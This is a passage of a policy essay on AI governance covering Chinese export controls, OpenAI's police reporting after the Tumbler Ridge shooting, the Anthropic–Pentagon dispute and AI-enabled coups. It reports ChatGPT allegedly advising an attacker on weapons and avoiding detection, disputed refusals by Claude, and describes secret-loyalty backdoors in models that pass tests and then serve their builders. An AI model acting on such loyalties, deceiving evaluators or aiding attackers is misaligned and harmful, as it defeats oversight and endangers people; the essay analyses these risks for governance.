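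Stricter American rules might also conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and argues that any licensing system should include speech protections in case they do.

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open models from some paperwork unless their models pose what the law calls systemic risk. The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, and requires the developer to assess and reduce it. The largest Chinese models took about twice that much computation to train, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

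China, where developers publish most of the leading open models, proposed export controls on 16 October 2026. Developers would need a licence to export the weights of a model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on any of several measures. The draft would also ban exporting AI that generates malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, and require a licence to export some AI that helps people find flaws, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The draft resembles the rule of Hendrycks and colleagues, although China also wants to protect its companies' intellectual property.

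The draft may restrict open releases much less than the thresholds suggest. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, says that publishing a model openly would qualify for an automatic licence. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) ("Revision of the technology export catalogue, part one") explains that companies must already register before they license a listed technology abroad, including a model's weights.

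Chinese developers have themselves begun to limit what they release. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release, that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model. Someone who has a model's weights may be able to train a missing ability back in, but that takes more work than removing a refusal.

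Z.ai instead delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 while selected security partners tested its safety for two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It also listed 2,436 flaws found in 269 open-source projects. Writing a patch for one serious flaw takes about two weeks on average, so many users could not have installed the repairs before anyone could download the model.

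## Monitoring chatbot users and reporting threats to the police

A company that keeps its model's weights private can see what people type into the model, so it may learn that a user is thinking about killing someone. It can refuse to help, close the account or tell the police. Telling the police is preventive policing, and it already happens on a small scale. OpenAI made more than 200 reports to the police between July and September 2026. In 2025 it banned a user without telling the police, and that user went on to carry out one of the deadliest shootings in Canadian history.

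### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge attacker

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed two members of her family at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025. According to a letter to Canada's AI minister from the company's vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026), an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned her but did not report her because they did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required. The company said it avoided reporting people too readily because an unannounced police visit can be distressing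 and raises privacy concerns (CityNews, *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026).

About a dozen OpenAI employees debated the case at the time, and some urged managers to warn the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*. British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, as Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports.

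The public has seen only parts of the conversations. In September 2026 the magazine Mother Jones reported that Van Rootselaar had used the banned account to discuss attacking a famous shopping mall. It also reported that she later used a second account, on which ChatGPT described how effective a shotgun would be in a crowded classroom and advised her on how to avoid detection. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment on the article, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. OpenAI has a system to detect banned users who return, but O'Leary acknowledged that the company found the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

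OpenAI's lawyers say that use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, and that none of its more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). Both descriptions could be accurate, since a person can write about mass violence for months without naming the eventual target.

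### How a conversation reaches the police

OpenAI described its policy publicly in August 2025, two months after the ban. A small team would review conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and could report "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. A fuller description followed in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026):

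1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. The tools include AI classifiers, blocklists and software that matches files against known ones.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged material in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time.
3. They dismiss the case, close the account or pass the case on. A ban can extend to the person's other accounts, and the user can appeal.
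4. Investigators assess the few cases that suggest serious real-world harm, using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
5. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

The threshold still contains the word "imminent", but OpenAI now applies it more flexibly, so reviewers can report a user who has not stated the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025. She also wrote that work on the criteria had begun several months before her letter, which suggests that OpenAI loosened them without rechecking accounts it had already banned. In March Canada's AI minister asked the company to revisit every message it had flagged in the past year, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages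 flagged for safety reasons*.

OpenAI handles threats of suicide differently. ChatGPT offers local helplines and encourages the user to contact a professional or somebody they trust. If a teenager shows signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert a parent without sharing the conversation.

In autumn 2026 the company announced more measures that do not involve the police. ChatGPT will give fewer details about the weapons used in past attacks and can end a conversation in serious cases. Repeated incidents can lead to a temporary suspension, and parents may learn of a teenager's suspension for violence, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*. ChatGPT will also limit the practical information about weapons it gives teenagers, even if nothing suggests they intend harm.

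### Two hundred reports

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline, so it is hard to say whether 200 reports in three months is too few or too many. Outsiders would need to know how many conversations the software flagged, how many accounts OpenAI closed for violence, and what the police found. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. With 400 million, OpenAI would have reported one user in two million that quarter. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027.

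Other published figures measure different things. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year, but that total includes people who broke its commercial terms or used Claude from countries it doesn't serve. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation over the same six months, about 300 times the number of violence reports it would make in half a year at the autumn rate. Part of the reason is that an illegal image is itself evidence of a crime, and software can recognize a copy of a known image. Matching text against known examples can't show whether someone who writes about killing means it.

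Some threats are hard to misread. OpenAI reported a 25-year-old man to the FBI after he described to ChatGPT how he intended to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend, according to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*. A court gave him eight years' probation and barred him from contacting her or owning firearms. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her, but the police had a named person to protect and the court had explicit threats to judge him by.

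Police could handle many more reports than they now receive. At the autumn rate, OpenAI would make about 800 reports a year. If each took 20 hours of police work, nine full-time officers could handle them all. Even a hundredfold increase would occupy only about 900 officers, spread over many countries. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, warns that a rule to report every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police. That seems right, but police workload is a weak objection to a moderately lower threshold, and the harm to people who meant nothing by what they wrote matters more.

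### What a conversation reveals about intent

A chat can reveal more about intent than Bostrom's freedom tag would. The tag's camera might show somebody handling a battery and a piece of metal, whereas a chatbot user may explain what the materials are for. But people also write about many things they will never do. They write crime novels, ask about the news and vent their anger. A reviewer sees only the text and has never met the person.

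The word "imminent" also causes difficulty, because it suits a decision about whether to send officers to someone's home that night but not one about a plan that may take months to form. The Tumbler Ridge attack was eight months away in June 2025, so the reviewers were literally right that it wasn't imminent. If OpenAI's figures are correct, monitoring for escalation would also have been misleading later, because the attacker wrote only a tenth as often in the last three months before the attack.

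A report from OpenAI might not have prevented the attack. Van Rootselaar already had a history of mental health contacts with the police, according to Newswav. The games platform Roblox had also banned her after finding a virtual shooting spree, and CityNews describes posts attributed to her on a website devoted to gore. The police and each company may have seen only part of a pattern that looked worse as a whole, and OpenAI's report would have added an important part. But combining such information routinely would require a shared database of troubling behaviour, which would include a great many people who never hurt anyone.

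Banning a user without telling anybody else shows the user that somebody noticed, but doesn't alert anyone who could intervene. In this case, the ban did not even end her access to ChatGPT.

### Therapists and banks

Some professions already have to report what their clients reveal. Psychotherapists in California, for example, have a duty to warn. In November 2026 OpenAI told a court there that it should not have the same duty, according to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*.

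That duty goes back to a murder in 1969. A student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her two months later. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect a patient's intended victim. Many other states adopted some version of the rule.

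OpenAI reasonably argues that it differs from a therapist, who has perhaps a few dozen patients and can question them, watch their faces and see them again next week. But OpenAI has a word-for-word record of its users' conversations, which most therapists lack. The Tarasoff case also suggests that calling the police may not be enough, since the psychologist did call them and Tarasoff was still killed.

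The duty to warn may have done more harm than good. In a 2014 paper, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that had adopted different versions of the rule at different times, and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn of threats increased homicides by about 5 percent. Patients may hide violent thoughts if they know that a therapist has to report them, and therapists may avoid treating dangerous people. This is one study, and homicide rates change for many other reasons, which are hard to separate from the law's effect. But in a country with 20,000 homicides a year, a 5 percent increase would mean 1,000 more deaths, many more than preventing a few shootings would avert.

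American banks report suspicious activity whenever they are in doubt, because the law punishes them much more for failing to report than for reporting needlessly. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the Treasury. In a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for banks, large banks said their systems produced about 16 million alerts in 2017, from which they filed some 640,000 reports. At the typical bank that kept track, about 4 percent of reports led investigators to ask for more information. If that share held for all the banks surveyed, investigators followed up about 26,000 reports, or one for every 600 alerts. These figures may understate how useful the reports are, since banks have an interest in making the duty look wasteful and investigators can search the reports without contacting a bank.

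Lawsuits could also push AI companies to report more users. If a court can hold OpenAI liable for failing to report a threat, but people it reports needlessly have no practical way to sue, its lawyers will advise it to report more. A legal duty to report would therefore work better if it also penalized careless reports, or protected companies that followed a sound procedure but made the wrong decision.

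### People who stop talking and people who leave

Edwards's result does not directly apply to chatbots. Therapy is meant to make people less dangerous, and a person who stops confiding in a therapist loses that help. What someone loses by not confiding in a chatbot is less clear. If the Mother Jones report is accurate, ChatGPT made at least one user more dangerous. But a lonely person may have nobody else to tell, and a good answer might persuade them to see a doctor. They will be less likely to ask if they fear a police visit. Nobody knows whether monitoring drives many people away from help, and the question is worth studying before governments make reporting compulsory.

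People who really intend harm can also use other models. An inquiry into the 2024 murder of three girls in Southport, England, heard about more than 30 cases of AI use in mass-casualty attacks, involving eleven different models, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*. OpenAI's threshold applies to only some of those models. Nobody monitors an open-weight model on a private computer, and the Canadian government's planned legislation, Bill C-34, would probably not change that. The bill defines a chatbot service as one that, among other things, communicates over the internet and is publicly accessible in Canada, as Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* explains.

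Careful users are the most likely to switch to unmonitored chatbots. A group planning a biological attack would surely consider who might read its messages, much as Aum Shinrikyo seems to have avoided suppliers that kept records, but an angry man who types threats against a former girlfriend into the best-known chatbot may not. Monitoring should therefore work best against impulsive violence by individuals, which is terrible but doesn't threaten civilization. It would work against the attackers in Bostrom's argument only if the monitored models were much better than any alternative.

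### Who checks the threshold

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. By November the company faced 41 lawsuits in California. Victims' families filed the first seven. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) describes 30 more, whose plaintiffs include teachers and students from the school. The province and the school district have also sued.

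OpenAI denies that it had a duty to tell the police. It also argues that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as speech, and that ChatGPT is a service, so the law on defective products does not apply. It has argued similarly about the duty to warn in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. No court had ruled on these claims in the Tumbler Ridge cases by late November. The judge had scheduled a hearing for 17 December on whether to move the cases to British Columbia and whether to unseal court records.

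The lawsuits may eventually show how the reviewers reasoned, but the process is slow. OpenAI wants the attacker's full chat history to stay sealed and says publication could harm the police investigation. The province replies that sealing it would hide more than 4,000 pages, and proposes blacking out only the sensitive parts. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also ordered the company to produce documents, and in October OpenAI asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The Canadian AI Safety Institute is also reviewing the company's practices.

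Civil-liberties groups object that monitoring treats everyone as a suspect, and that companies use their own private rules to decide whose words reach the police. They are also concerned about the records that companies keep. Matt Hatfield of the Canadian group OpenMedia opposes a separate bill on police access to data because it would make companies hold a "filing cabinet" on people not suspected of any crime, The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026) reports.

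Independent review partly answers this objection. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* criticizes the lack of any Canadian regulator able to examine these decisions, which American companies make alone. Bill C-34 would create a Digital Safety Commission and require companies to publish safety plans with evidence that their measures work. The bill had not become law by late September, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

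A regulator could estimate how often a company makes the wrong decision about reporting users by auditing a small sample of cases. Suppose reviewers decided against reporting 50,000 flagged users in a year, and an auditor read 500 of these cases chosen at random. If five should have been reported to the police, the company probably missed about 500 in total. The auditor could also read a sample of the reports and count how many were groundless. Only the several hundred people sampled would lose more privacy, and the public would learn both error rates.

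Companies can also limit what they look for, for example to threats of death or serious injury, and tell users in advance what those limits are. They can't always warn a person before reporting them, because a real attacker might then act sooner. But if the police found nothing, the company could notify the person and offer an appeal. OpenAI offers appeals against bans, which might harm an innocent person less than a police file would.

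Technical design could help too. In OpenAI's process, software scans conversations first and people read what it flags, so nobody has to read most conversations. Nielsen's provably beneficial surveillance would go further. It would protect a novelist from curious employees, but a classifier could still mistake the novel for a real plan.

### Whether a more dangerous model needs closer monitoring

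A company might monitor chatbot conversations because the model may make users more dangerous, or because a conversation may reveal that a user is already dangerous. The second reason has little to do with AI, since a diary or an email can reveal the same thing. Anyone who would let a company scan chats for signs of an ordinary shooting should be able to explain why it should not also scan private letters. One possible answer is that the chatbot replies and may encourage the user.

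The first reason does depend on how much help the model can give. A person with a gun needs little help to shoot people in a school, and some of the help described at the Southport Inquiry was also slight, such as a map of a school campus. A model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic pathogen would add much more, so the case for monitoring its use is stronger.

It might seem to follow that companies should report people on weaker evidence when the possible harm is greater. Let p be the chance that a user will attack, s the chance that a report stops the attack, L the number of deaths, and c the harm of a needless report, measured in deaths. Leaving aside its effect on other users, a report is worthwhile when

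p > c / (s × L).

Suppose that reporting a would-be attacker prevents the attack half the time, and that a needless report does a thousandth as much harm as a death. For an attack that would kill eight people, the company should report anyone whose chance of attacking is above one in 4,000. That already seems a much lower threshold than "imminent and credible". For a pathogen that would kill a million, the threshold falls to one in 500 million. No company could be sure that any user's chance of attacking was below that, so under this formula it would report nearly all its users.

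The result is absurd partly because c would not stay small if a company reported people on almost no evidence. The police would stop reading the reports and users would stop trusting the service. The result is also an example of the problem noted at the start, that a large enough disaster seems to justify any measure. Under a better policy, a company would monitor a topic more closely the more harm it could lead to, but would call the police only when it had evidence about the particular person. Few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, so software can check every request on that topic and refuse the worst ones. Researchers who need an answer can prove who they are, as security professionals do to get fewer restrictions on hacking questions. Repeated attempts to get around the refusals, together with talk of killing, might be evidence that someone intends murder, but a refused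 question about a virus is not.

Monitoring chatbot users mostly delays plotters, because those who wait for open-weight models to catch up with the monitored ones will probably find a capable model that nobody monitors. If they order synthetic DNA, the suppliers will still see the order.

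## Leaders who command AI: surveillance and the seizure of power

Most ways of controlling individuals give somebody else more power over them. An official who can search everyone's conversations, or an executive whose company runs the most capable AI, might be able to do more harm than any private attacker. If control must grow with destructive power, control over these officials and executives must grow too.

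Leaders who command AI fit into Sotos's model as extra actors who could cause a catastrophe. E, the number of such actors, rises only slightly because there are few of these leaders. But they already have money, staff and legal authority, so their attempts are much more likely to succeed than a lone attacker's. The harm may also last longer. A dictatorship might deprive a whole population of its freedom for generations, even if it killed few people and left the economy intact, and so never met Bostrom's definition of devastation.

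### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson ask how a society can have a strong government without being at its mercy. They argue that liberty survives in a narrow corridor where the state, which they call Leviathan after Thomas Hobbes's 1651 book, is about as strong as society. Outside that corridor, either the state is absent and nobody can stop feuds or local strongmen, or it is despotic and nobody can stop the government.

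Collective control can grow without reducing freedom, as long as citizens, courts and the press get better at checking the government as it gains new powers. Each new power needs a matching check, but a government can often buy a surveillance system faster than a country can build an institution to supervise it.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could push a country out of the corridor on either side. They define AGI as a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. A government could use it for surveillance and control until the state became despotic. Or private groups could gain so much power from it that the state lost its legitimacy and could no longer govern.

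They trace these dangers partly to the way officials make decisions. A police officer can decide not to arrest a peaceful protester, and a tax inspector can treat a late return as an honest mistake. If software makes such decisions, a leader could change them all overnight with one instruction. The software might well be fairer than the officials it replaced, but a leader would no longer have to persuade thousands of people to enforce a cruel policy.

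AI doesn't automatically strengthen a state, though. Bullock and colleagues cite a field study of software that identified fraudulent companies for a tax department. Inspections confirmed that the companies did not exist, but the department often followed up late or inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the results. Such inefficiency protects citizens only by accident, and a government determined to find its opponents would probably fix it.

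### Hammond's case for a stronger state

Samuel Hammond had already argued that the two dangers are connected, in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where he works. He asks readers to imagine that everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that can see through walls and clothing. Society could respond in three ways. People could get used to having no privacy, people could protect themselves with lead underwear and thicker walls, or the government could ban the glasses and inspect people to enforce the ban. A voluntary agreement not to wear them would not last, because each person would gain from wearing them whatever others did.

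The reasoning resembles that of Hobbes, who thought that people without a government live in fear because even the weakest can find a way to kill the strongest. He concluded that they should accept a ruler powerful enough to keep the peace. If technology makes individuals more dangerous to each other, his argument gets stronger. Hammond accordingly warns that increasing people's natural liberty can be oppressive, at least for a while.

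Hammond's main example is the aftermath of 11 September 2001, when 19 terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people. The United States tightened airport and border security and passed new surveillance laws. He thinks the country overreacted. He cites an estimate that fear of flying caused about 1,600 extra traffic deaths in the following year, roughly half the number killed in the attacks. Fear of terrorism later faded, but the security measures stayed, and the government has turned some of them on domestic threats.

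Hammond argues that a small minority can set the rules for everyone, as when schools ban peanuts although fewer than 2 percent of Americans are allergic to them. He expects dangerous misuse of AI to be similarly rare, but if AI made attacks possible anywhere, parks and shops might start to operate like airports. He fears that liberal democracy could then give way to either an AI-powered surveillance state or political fragmentation.

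This prediction about what frightened societies do doesn't show that they would be right to do it. Hammond's own example suggests that control can grow faster than the danger and outlast it. He would rather speed up defensive AI, the equivalent of lead underwear, so that a surveillance state is not the easiest option. He also values open-source models as a check on concentrated power, but warns that if they spread offensive abilities faster than defences can adapt, they could bring about the surveillance state their supporters fear.

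### What Anthropic and the Pentagon demanded

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, came into conflict over who should set limits on the government's use of AI. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for purposes including offensive hacking and analysing foreign intelligence. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not directly see what the Pentagon did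 with the model.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei wrote to the department that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy commercial records of people's movements without a warrant, and AI could combine millions of these records into detailed profiles. He also considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

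Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered in January that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. When he met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February, he called their concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries, and bar it from working with the government. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

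Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws.

The department's supporters see this as a question of reliability. Writing for a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on. A commander who has planned an operation around a model needs to know that the model will work.

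### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. She wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

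On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing it, had not given it a fair chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the law it invoked for this designation. A four-page memorandum contained the government's entire rationale, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin also thought the threats were inconsistent, since Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he labelled it a danger. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

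The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The department feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. It pointed out that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms.

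Lin's order gives some reason to doubt this evidence. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had also said publicly that Anthropic never objected to a particular military operation, which is hard to reconcile with the department's account.

Both rulings can stand. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions but held that the law before it does not require a bad motive. The majority focused on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law did require malice.

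The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the military, but other federal agencies may use it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). On 18 November the government asked the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought the court would probably grant it, because since 2018 the court had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

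The department has not softened its position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, as saying on 20 November that Anthropic forbids using its software for weapons development and "battlefield management applications". Those restrictions are much broader than the two that Anthropic insisted on keeping, according to Lin's order. The article also reports that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed.

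### Who should set the limits

The lawsuits are about how the government may treat a supplier that won't help it use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Neither court had to decide whether the government may use AI in these ways.

The department has a good argument against leaving this decision to suppliers. Voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. If a few companies could decide which lawful operations the military carries out, their power would also need control. Anthropic's best answer is that it stated its terms in advance and the department could buy from another company. A company that declines to sell a service has much less power than one that secretly sabotages it.

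A supplier's restrictions are also a weak protection against surveillance. The department can turn to a less demanding supplier, just as a careless developer can release the kind of open-weight model that others have held back. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, so it could not have detected a violation of its prohibitions. The prohibitions did force a public argument about uses that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. But fewer suppliers will start such an argument if they fear losing all their military business.

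Both sides' complaints are reasons for Congress to set the limits. "All lawful uses" protects citizens only as well as the law does, and Amodei's objection was that the law is out of date. Legislation would bind every supplier and every agency, and courts could enforce it. It would also address the department's worry that a private company had taken over a public decision. But a legislature loyal to the leader might refuse to pass such a law or repeal it later.

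The dispute divided people in unexpected ways. Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google, retired senior military officers, 149 former judges and Hammond's own think tank.

### Replacing the people who can refuse

People who want to seize power have always needed help. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. Surveillance has required help too. The East German Stasi had about 90,000 full-time employees, any of whom might have leaked secrets or refused orders.

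Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought, that advanced AI could remove the protection that comes from leaders needing other people's cooperation. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would not have to persuade people to do it.

A coup is less likely to succeed when it needs many people to cooperate. Suppose it needs 100 officers, each with a 95 percent chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them cooperate is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. If AI that always obeys replaces 90 of them, the chance rises to about 60 percent. Real officers watch each other and tend to join whichever side seems to be winning, so the true figures would be less extreme, but replacing officers with AI would still leave fewer people who could refuse.

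Davidson and his colleagues name three risk factors. The first is AI with a singular loyalty, which openly obeys one person ahead of the law or the constitution. A head of state might demand this of military robots, arguing that it keeps the chain of command clear, and the army might rush to accept them because of competition with other countries.

AI could also have a secret loyalty. The head of an AI company, or anyone else with access to the training process, could build a model that behaves normally in tests but serves its builder at a critical moment. If that model later helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. An army that bought robots running on such a model would not know whose orders they would follow in a crisis.

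The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to very capable AI. A small group with sole access to such a model could use it to plan strategy, design weapons, break into computers and influence the public. The group might gain a decisive advantage before outsiders knew the model existed. This danger grows if AI speeds up AI research, because the leading company could then pull further ahead.

The scenario assumes AI that doesn't yet exist. Armies still depend on people, and robots would have to take over a great deal of physical work before a leader could do without soldiers. Davidson and his colleagues reply that a coup may not need a whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces stayed in their barracks. Surveillance doesn't require robots, so a government could use AI to watch and intimidate its opponents long before it could replace its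 troops. This makes a gradual takeover by a leader already in office more plausible in the near future than a sudden one that relies on robots.

### Remedies for coups

To keep AI systems from being loyal to a single leader, Davidson and his colleagues recommend that AI in government and the military obey the law ahead of any leader, and that no one person command enough military AI to stage a coup. They also recommend that governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. An AI soldier that refused an illegal order would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide.

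Such refusals need not conflict with the Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses, since an order to seize parliament is unlawful. But it can be hard to decide at the time whether an order is lawful. A human officer who is unsure can consult a lawyer or delay. If a model wrongly refuses a lawful order in battle, people may die, and the appeals court thought the department could reasonably fear this. Designers could limit refusals to flagrant cases, such as attacks on the country's own legislature, where mistakes should be rare.

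The recommended remedy for secret loyalties is auditing, including inspection of the data and methods used in training. The recommended remedy for exclusive access is to share powerful models with several independent bodies and keep those bodies informed of what the company has built. Sharing models this way conflicts somewhat with staged access, but less so if the additional users are courts, legislators and independent evaluators rather than the general public.

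In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to this. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Evaluators who can watch a model being trained have a better chance of finding a secret loyalty than those who test only the finished model, which may have learned to pass their tests. They would also know about a powerful model before the public did. But a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can also dismiss them, so they need a secure right to stay and to report what they find.

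On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. Each company promises four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor the abilities and alignment of its models during training and use.
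2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not appoint a common government auditor or prescribe a testing method. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the text as saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law eventually.

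The table compares the accord and the evaluators with the three risks.

| Risk | What evaluators inside a company could do | What the accord adds |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | Little, if a government modifies the model after buying it | Little, because it covers companies and not the government's own use |
| Secret loyalty | Inspect training and test for hidden behaviour | An outside check on alignment, if the auditor sees enough |
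| Exclusive access | Learn early what the company has built | Reports to the board, but no duty to share access |

The accord addresses accidents and misuse by customers better than misuse by a company's own leaders. It lists cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems by themselves. Its auditors check that a company's controls work as intended, but that offers little protection if the leader who sets those controls is the threat. A board committee may not help either if the leader can replace the directors, as Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta because he holds a majority of the shareholder votes. The president who signed the accord accepted no new limits on his own use of AI.

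### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

A society deciding whether to add a form of control has to compare the risks on both sides. Let r be the amount by which the control lowers the probability of a catastrophe, and C the harm the catastrophe would do. Let a be the amount by which it raises the probability of tyranny, and T the harm of that tyranny. K is the everyday cost, including money, lost privacy and useful work that the control prevents. The control is justified only if

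r × C > a × T + K.

For some measures, a is practically zero. Nobody can use an air filter to oppress people, so it only has to be worth its price. For surveillance, a might be the most important number in the inequality.

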